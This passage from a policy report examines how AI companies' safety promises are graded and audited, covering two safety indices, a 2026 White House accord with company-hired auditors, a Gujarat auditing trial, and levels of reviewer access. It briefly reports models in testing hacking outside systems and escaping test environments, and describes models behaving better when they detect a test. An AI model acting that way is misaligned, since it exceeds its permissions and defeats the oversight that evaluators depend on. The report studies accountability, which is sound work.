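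Many of these frameworks make a company's standard depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI disclosed the change publicly. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's 2025 framework already had a similar condition. Its highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it would no longer apply once a rival's model could do the same.

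Each of these clauses is defensible for the reason Anthropic gave, but together they could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can cite that release when relaxing its own safeguards, and a third can then cite both.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, this support depended on several leading companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide, and no company offered to go first. A reviewer could have scored the earlier pledges company by company, but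 can't score these until the companies agree on what they would all have to do.

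## Repeated grades for AI companies

Two reviews have graded AI companies often enough that readers can look for change. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index four times since November 2024. A team from Stanford and other universities has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since October 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. Both teams have obtained new information from companies, mainly by asking for it. It is much harder to show that a bad grade has changed how a company builds or tests its models.

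### Seven experts and an average

The Future of Life Institute published the newest edition of its Safety Index in July 2026 and still listed it as current on 2 December. It covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey emailed to the companies.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert took the domains closest to their own field and gave every company one letter grade per domain, weighing that domain's indicators as they thought best. They did not score the 37 indicators individually. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. It averaged the experts' numbers for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the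 overall score.

The table gives overall grades for the last two editions and domain grades for July 2026. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
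| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
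| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text is a little imprecise about these grades. It says that no company exceeded C- on existential safety, although the best grade in its table is D+, and one sentence gives OpenAI a C+ overall.

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C was a drop of 0.03 points. The institute seems to round down, so a company needs 2.3 for a C+, and OpenAI went from just above that line to just below it. A change this small could easily come from the graders. Suppose five experts grade each domain and one of them marks OpenAI down by 0.3 in one domain. The domain score would fall by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, so three such changes among 30 grades would account for the whole drop. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate error bars like those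 the UBC team published.

### Only Meta went up

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the later one. The top three companies' scores barely changed, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point.

New criteria explain little of this. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain for July 2026, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military uses of their models. Four companies' grades in that domain rose and only two fell. The top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell furthest in risk assessment, where the six indicators stayed the same. Both had a B there in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and a C+ seven months later. The companies may have tested their models less thoroughly. The experts may also have expected more of companies whose models had become more dangerous,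 or the panel's one new member may have been a harsh grader.

The survey had some effect on the grades, because answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Five companies answered in December 2025, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called "a win for transparency". Five also answered in 2026, though not the same five. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the Safety Index began, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta did reply, apparently after sitting out the previous round, and its grade rose from D- to D+. Z.ai also answered, but its grade still fell from C- to D, so the survey can't fully explain the changes in grades.

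The reviewers also cited the companies' conduct. They credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more testing. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children and to "nudify" others.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the edition after it dropped its promise to pause. Reviewers criticised this change but judged the new framework the most detailed of the five that companies had published, with outside reviews of its risk reports and a named officer responsible for the policy. A grade for a framework's overall quality can therefore rise even when the company withdraws the framework's most important promise.

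The leading companies' grades look better over a longer period. In the first edition, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since risen to a C. That could reflect better practice, fuller evidence from the companies, or a more lenient panel.

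### One hundred questions about disclosure

The Transparency Index is narrower and grades only what companies disclose. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's leading model and award one point for each adequate disclosure. The questions cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, including its risks, and how people use it after release. A company can earn a point by publishing alarming test results, so a high score isn't evidence that a model is safe.

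| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | All 14 companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 questions and the same standard for a point as the 2023 index, so easier questions don't explain the jump in scores. The main change was that companies now filled in a report, and many included information they had never published. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 questions, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only seven points higher than in 2023.

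Even some of those seven points may come from information that was already public in 2023 but that the researchers missed. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent repeat their search for information on the six companies that did not submit reports. On about 13 questions per company, the agent found relevant information that the team had overlooked, and on about eight it missed information that the team had found.

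Some of the points in 2024 were also easy to earn. The average score on data labour, meaning the people companies pay to write or label training data, rose from 17 to 50 percent. Much of that rise came from three developers who said they used no outside data workers. Among the other 11, the average was 36 percent.

### A fall of 17 points, or of six

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because only nine of the 100 questions stayed exactly the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

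Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

The average for these nine developers fell six points, from about 55 to 49. The rest of the 17-point drop came from changes in which developers were on the list. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Among the nine, IBM and Writer rose a lot, while the other seven lost about 15 points on average.

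Companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that left the work to the researchers. Only the company can reveal certain facts, such as how it divides its computing power among teams. The companies that declined to prepare reports may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions about things that are public by nature, such as terms of use and downloadable model weights. The companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, a much smaller difference than for the full set of questions.

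The best evidence of a real retreat comes from comparing what the same company disclosed on the same subject in both years, because a harder questionnaire can't account for those changes. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy used in training. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and no longer listed the behaviours it permits and prohibits. Mistral's leading model in 2024 had downloadable weights, but its 2025 one did not. Wan and colleagues link these changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market.

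### What companies did because someone was scoring them

The Transparency Index has had a clear effect on disclosure. During the 2024 review, AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model under review, and Aleph Alpha and Stability AI substantially revised theirs. For the first time, AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models. The causal link is unusually direct because the companies released the information in reports they wrote for the reviewers.

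The security of model weights is another example. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing adequate on it by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had disclosed their protections against theft, and Wan and colleagues say their review prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different companies and applied different standards, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. But Anthropic and Google, which refused to answer other questions partly on security grounds, both disclosed enough to earn this point, which supports the argument that a company can say something useful about its defences without helping a thief.

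The 2024 transparency scores don't show that an earlier bad score made companies more open. The eight developers with a score from 2023 averaged about 58, and so did the six newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from an audit of face recognition systems. In that audit, the three companies whose systems researchers had already tested had reduced their error gaps between demographic groups a year later, while two companies new to the audit still had large gaps. For the transparency scores, being asked for a report seems to have mattered more than having a previous score. The test is weak, though, because the newcomers had volunteered and could read the 2023 results before they wrote their reports.

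Bommasani and colleagues are cautious about attributing changes to their index, because companies rarely explain why they change and usually have several reasons. They do cite one study that concluded that a 2018 ranking of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression had influenced the companies. The study drew on interviews with people at 11 of the companies and 14 civil society groups. Nobody seems to have published similar interviews about AI grades.

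Cooperation with the Transparency Index has since dropped. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted submitted reports in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral stopped preparing their own reports, although Anthropic still commented at length on its draft scores. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

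A company can also benefit from refusing to take part. Microsoft took part in 2024, declined in 2025 and got no score. The researchers scored six companies without their help because they considered those companies too important to leave out, but a company can't know in advance whether it will be one of them. The UBC team avoided this problem by scoring every country whose catch was above a fixed amount.

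The companies that did take part still left a lot out. Google gave reasons for some of its refusals, such as the risk of revealing trade secrets or helping people corrupt its training data. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. These answers are at least more useful than silence, because readers learn that the company has the information and has decided not to share it.

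Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little from reaching the top. IBM, which scored 95, had more to gain because it advertises its models as trustworthy and sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are building on. It also copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost every time. Its score therefore reflects both openness and careful attention to the marking scheme.

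The survey is again the clearest result for the Safety Index. The institute publishes companies' answers in full, and some of them are more informative than a grade. For instance, only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use of its models. It indicated that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Changes in policy are harder to credit to the grades. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks between the last two editions, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The next Transparency Index will have a similar problem, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Scores on that subject should therefore rise even if the index has no influence.

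The institute gives each company a list of ways to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort", and could use these lists in a later edition to look for signs that the grades influence companies. Some items are specific enough to check, such as Z.ai publishing a whistleblower policy or OpenAI ending its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers. If several companies took listed steps that no law required, the evidence of influence would be much stronger. However, the experts choose their own weights, so no company can tell how many points a given step would earn.

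### Objections to the Safety Index

One obvious complaint is that the Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that discloses a lot but disagrees with the campaign could therefore lose credit for openness. Two of the seven experts also lead advocacy groups. One of them, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" on the page that presents the grades.

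The institute replies that it chose experts without conflicts of interest and left all the scoring to them. Its president, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". The institute's best defence is that it publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so companies can dispute specific facts. But its staff still choose the indicators, and an expert with no ties to AI companies isn't necessarily neutral about how dangerous AI is.

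Academic graders can have conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman of the Transparency Index team took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and another member, Percy Liang, co-founded an AI company. The team disclosed both facts, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's work.

A second complaint is that the grades are expert impressions. The institute concedes that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them choose their own weights makes it harder to keep the grading consistent. On governance, for example, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others thought it worth noting that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. For the Transparency Index, two researchers score every question separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89 percent of the time. But it is much easier to agree on whether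 a company has disclosed something than on the quality of a plan for controlling superhuman AI. Experts can also respond to a serious incident that no checklist covers.

The institute also concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it, or always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It left out the protection of model weights for this reason. The Stanford team included it, but only had to establish whether a company had disclosed its protections, not whether they worked.

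The overall grade also combines different things. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic ranked first while facing questions about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. Anthropic's grade for current harms rose in that edition of the index, which was the first to include military use. The institute describes its indicators as a subset of important practices and publishes the domain grades separately, which helps readers who look beyond the overall grade.

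This mixture is the biggest drawback for anyone who wants to know whether companies keep their promises. Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns the Seoul commitments. Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for safety frameworks because neither has published one. Mistral had promised in Seoul to do so by February 2025, but DeepSeek never signed, so the grade doesn't show which company broke a promise.

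## The 2026 White House Accord and auditors hired by the companies

The Safety Index and the Transparency Index rely on public documents and what companies choose to disclose. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to let an auditor examine their safety controls from the inside. But each company hires its own auditor, and none has promised to publish the findings.

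### Four promises and six signatures

The accord is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of its four commitments. Each company promises to have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
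2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of its board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The promise about hacking followed a series of disclosures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases at Anthropic alone in which models being tested entered outside systems without permission.

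The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In December the White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI, but no company had joined or left. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) explain in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that xAI is now part of SpaceX. They also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them, so a company could comply with parts of the accord without changing anything.

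Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other companies signed it. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive had the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated the draft. The governments that the UBC team scored had also written their own code, but over more than four years, and its article on fisheries management alone had 46 clauses.

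The accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding", and its last paragraph leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, but the United States was not among them. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told the news agency AFP that the audit was the accord's strongest tool, though it would not stop incidents like the hacking cases. Barbry also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

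### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies met and agreed on five dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
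| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check its compliance (an aim) | 31 January 2027 |

The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

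The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The company has to hire the auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. If the board committee does meet in January, it will probably review compliance without a finished audit.

Neither the four commitments nor the five deadlines include a promise to publish the audits. Only the roadmap comes with a promise to announce anything, so outsiders may have to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and, if so, which one.

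According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, and has commissioned a report on risks that include "model control and accountability". If the 120 days run from 15 October, they end in mid-February, about six weeks after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the task force is unlikely to have seen a completed audit by then.

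### The accord's auditors and the UBC team

| | UBC audit | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The UBC team appointed itself | Each company hires its own |
| Who pays | WWF supported the work | Presumably the company |
| What standard applies | Article 7 of the FAO Code | Whether the company's controls are "operating as intended" |
| Who reads the result | Anyone | The company's board committee |

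WWF had a reason to welcome low scores, while an auditor that wants a company to renew its contract has a reason to give high ones.

The standard may be a bigger problem than the money. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the test as whether AI systems work as their designers intended. If a company built a monitor that it expected to catch half of its models' attempts to hack other systems, and the monitor caught half, an honest auditor would have to report that it was working as intended. The UBC team, by contrast, could fail a country that faithfully enforced a weak law.

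The minimum standards due in January could help, but the companies will jointly write those too. Each company will then hire its own auditor, so Musk was not quite accurate when he said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". An auditor could use an outside standard instead. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions one that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies. The accord does not require it or any other outside standard.

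It helps for directors to read the reports because they can order changes. But customers and legislators will learn only what the company decides to tell them, so a company could publicise a good report and withhold a bad one. Nestlé's use of its FTSE4Good listing shows how heavily a company can promote a passing result.

### Why a company might reasonably hire its own auditor

An auditor under contract can see much more than an outsider if the company lets it read test logs, question staff and try out the controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In internal emails, executives had called for faster testing. Nobody scoring OpenAI's public documents would have found those emails, but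 an auditor with access to internal records might have.

Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That is partly true, but the difficulty also depends on how much access a company gives outsiders.

Confidentiality matters most for security, such as the protection of model weights. An auditor can report a weakness privately to the people who can fix it. The auditor can also test whether a control works in practice, which the UBC team would have called implementation, whereas the AI scorecards have mostly had to score intentions.

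Hiring auditors is also fast. The companies are due to have them three months after signing, while the UBC team needed nearly three years to produce one round of scores. The companies can also afford thorough audits, unlike ATNI, which had to skip fieldwork on baby formula marketing because of the cost.

However, a company could give the same access, under the same confidentiality agreement, to an auditor chosen and paid by someone else. A field experiment with factories in India tested almost exactly that change.

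### Gujarat's polluters and their auditors

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules had safeguards that the accord lacks. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

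Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, moved to the new system, which changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
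- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Toward the end of the trial, the agency back-checked a random sample of them too and found that 29 percent of the audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones.

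Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement probably came from the change in incentives and not from better auditors.

The plants also became cleaner, and the dirtiest improved the most. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, gives the reduction as 28 percent.

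Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the trial suggests the bonus for accuracy helped on its own. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software that prevents both auditors and officials from influencing who audits whom.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, but the finding about auditors seems likely to, because any auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI may have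 only a few possible clients, so losing even one could hurt its business.

Auditors hired by the companies still have a reputation to protect. An auditor that approved a company's controls shortly before a serious hacking incident would look incompetent, but only if outsiders knew what it had approved. Auditors of company accounts in the United States also answer to an oversight body, set up under a 2002 law, that decides who may do the work and can fine them, but the accord has no equivalent body.

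The finding that plants cut pollution is harder to apply to the accord. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings. Duflo and colleagues think that plants cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports. Under the accord, an accurate but critical audit goes to the company's own directors. They may act on it, but the Gujarat trial provides no evidence that they would.

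The trial does not show that publishing audits works either, because the reports went to the regulator, not the public. J-PAL also describes public star ratings for large polluters in neighbouring Maharashtra, where early results suggest that a public rating makes a plant more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. This is encouraging for scorecards, but it too depended on a regulator taking action.

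Back-checks would be harder too. A second pollution inspector can take a sample from the same place and compare it with a numerical limit, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI company has its models under control. A second auditor could rerun the same tests on the same version of a model, or stage a simulated attack to see whether a monitor catches it. But this wouldn't settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because two honest auditors could still disagree about that.

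Six companies could easily pay into a common pool, but someone would have to run it. One candidate is the government's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November, however, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The companies also have political ties. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times.

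A random draw like Gujarat's would give officials and companies less influence over the choice of auditor. Someone would still have to decide which auditors qualified for the draw, and if only a few did, that decision could matter more than the draw.

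## What a reviewer would need to see inside an AI company

Fishing leaves traces that other people record, so the UBC team could score 53 countries without any right to see government files. Parliaments publish their fisheries laws. Boats land fish in ports where buyers and customs officers see it, and a government that understates its exports can't change the import figures of the country that bought them. Satellites and coastguards track vessels, and scientists survey the stocks. The scores were much more doubtful where nobody kept such records, as with lost nets.

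Much of what AI companies promise leaves no comparable trace. A company tests its models on its own computers, so outsiders can't tell if it cuts a test short. The decision to release a model despite a worrying result may appear only in a few emails. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so even the company may not notice. If only the company's staff use a model, there are no customers to report how it behaves.

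Some evidence is available outside the company. Anyone can query a released model, and outside testers keep their own records, as do organisations whose systems a model has broken into. The Governor of California's announcement of new AI safety proposals, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But victims' records show only that a precaution failed or was missing, not which companies are taking precautions now.

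### Six levels of access

An access level is how much a company lets a reviewer see. These six run roughly from the easiest to grant to the hardest:

1. public documents
2. self-reports on a standard form
3. confidential documents
4. interviews with staff, and information from whistleblowers
5. test records and access to the models
6. checks of security and of models used only inside the company

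Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments at level 1, so they couldn't tell whether a company had failed to act or had acted without reporting it. A standard form helps a little, because every company gets the same questions and a missing answer is visible.

The main standard form for AI companies is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched it in February 2025 to monitor a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up for developers of advanced AI. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* introduced the first 19 organisations' reports, and the first round produced 25 in all, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Each report appears under the organisation's name, which is an improvement on FAO's summaries of its questionnaire, where individual countries' answers were mostly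 hidden.

In May 2026 the OECD released a second version, with separate questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google had pledged to take part in the first round but were not on the new list, although organisations can submit a report at any time.

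The OECD does not vouch for the contents of the reports. *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, notes that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The reports therefore have the same weakness as the fisheries ministries' answers to FAO.

Confidential documents allow the first real checks. If a framework requires a safety committee to approve each release, a reviewer can check whether the committee's minutes exist and predate the release. Incident reports and approval emails are useful in the same way. All these documents become less useful once staff know a reviewer will read them, because people may move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record.

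Interviews can reveal what people do when a rule is inconvenient. But employees may hold back if they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares that would lose value. Private interviews and anonymous surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. Whistleblowers may volunteer facts that a reviewer didn't think to ask about, but a reviewer can't count on anyone coming forward.

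Test records let a reviewer see every test the company ran, including those it didn't publish, and repeat a sample. Access to the model needs to include a version with its safeguards off, because a reviewer who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model is able to explain how to make a weapon. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a harder difficulty, the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. A company could give reviewers a safer model than the one it uses, and a model might behave better when it detects a test.

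Level 6 is the most intrusive. To check security, a reviewer needs to see who has opened which files, and preferably to stage a simulated theft. To find undisclosed models, a reviewer can add up the computing power used by the company's declared projects and compare it with the total its machines used. A large unexplained difference could mean poor bookkeeping or a hidden model.

### Which promises need which evidence

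| Commitment | Evidence that would settle it | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | The framework and its publication date | 1 |
| Have outside experts test models | Contracts, and the testers' own account of what they did and when | 3 |
| Protect staff who raise safety concerns | Private interviews, including with people who have raised concerns | 4 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities before release | Dated test logs, and a repeat of some of the tests | 5 |
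| Hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's limit | Test results, the record of the decision, and a check that staff aren't using the model internally | 6 |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Access logs and a simulated theft | 6 |

A reviewer may get an answer sooner if, for example, outside testers publish their own report. But no commitment in the table has level 2 as its lowest level. A reviewer can use a self-report to decide where to look, but it contains nothing to check the claim against.

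Even the evidence in the table has limits. A simulated theft that fails shows only that one method of attack failed. A reviewer checking the promise to hold back a dangerous model could establish that the company respected its own limit, but not that the limit was sensible.

### How access would change one score

An invented example shows how much the level of access can matter. Suppose a scorer uses the UBC method to rate, from 0 to 10, how well a company protects its weights. The company has published one paragraph stating that it restricts access and watches for insider threats. The scorer's best estimate is 2, with a plausible range of 0 to 8. The upper limit is high because a company with excellent defences might prefer not to describe them.

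With the UBC software's triangular distribution, the quartiles would be 2.0 and about 4.5, so half the random draws would fall between them.

The company then lets a reviewer inside. The reviewer reads the access logs, interviews the security team and watches a simulated theft fail, then sets the lowest score at 5, the best estimate at 6 and the highest score at 7. The quartiles are about 5.7 and 6.3, so the error bar is less than a quarter as wide as before.

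Inside access also raised the range of scores. Two thirds of the draws based on public evidence fell below the UBC team's fail line of 4, but none did with inside access. The outside scorer had not made a mistake, since 6 lay within the original range, though only one in twelve of the original draws was that high.

A second company could publish the same paragraph while letting half its staff copy the weights. An outside scorer, however careful, would have to give both companies the same score. An inside reviewer could easily tell them apart. But the narrower range would still reflect only that reviewer's doubts, and a company that had tightened its practices just for the visit might score too high.

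### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outside firm could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. It treats judging whether the framework is good enough as a separate kind of review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

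The proposal sorts the evidence into four groups. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company means to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and meetings, and technical sources include test results, system logs and the models. The proposal also offers three designs.

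| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, plus a firm that tests AI models | The same, plus specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four groups |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays certain steps until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain steps until it complies in more areas |
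| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two designs for a first review. But the minimalist one would add very little, because the reviewer would mostly see what managers had written about their intentions, and the public might not learn the result. Someone who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises would need at least the more ambitious design.

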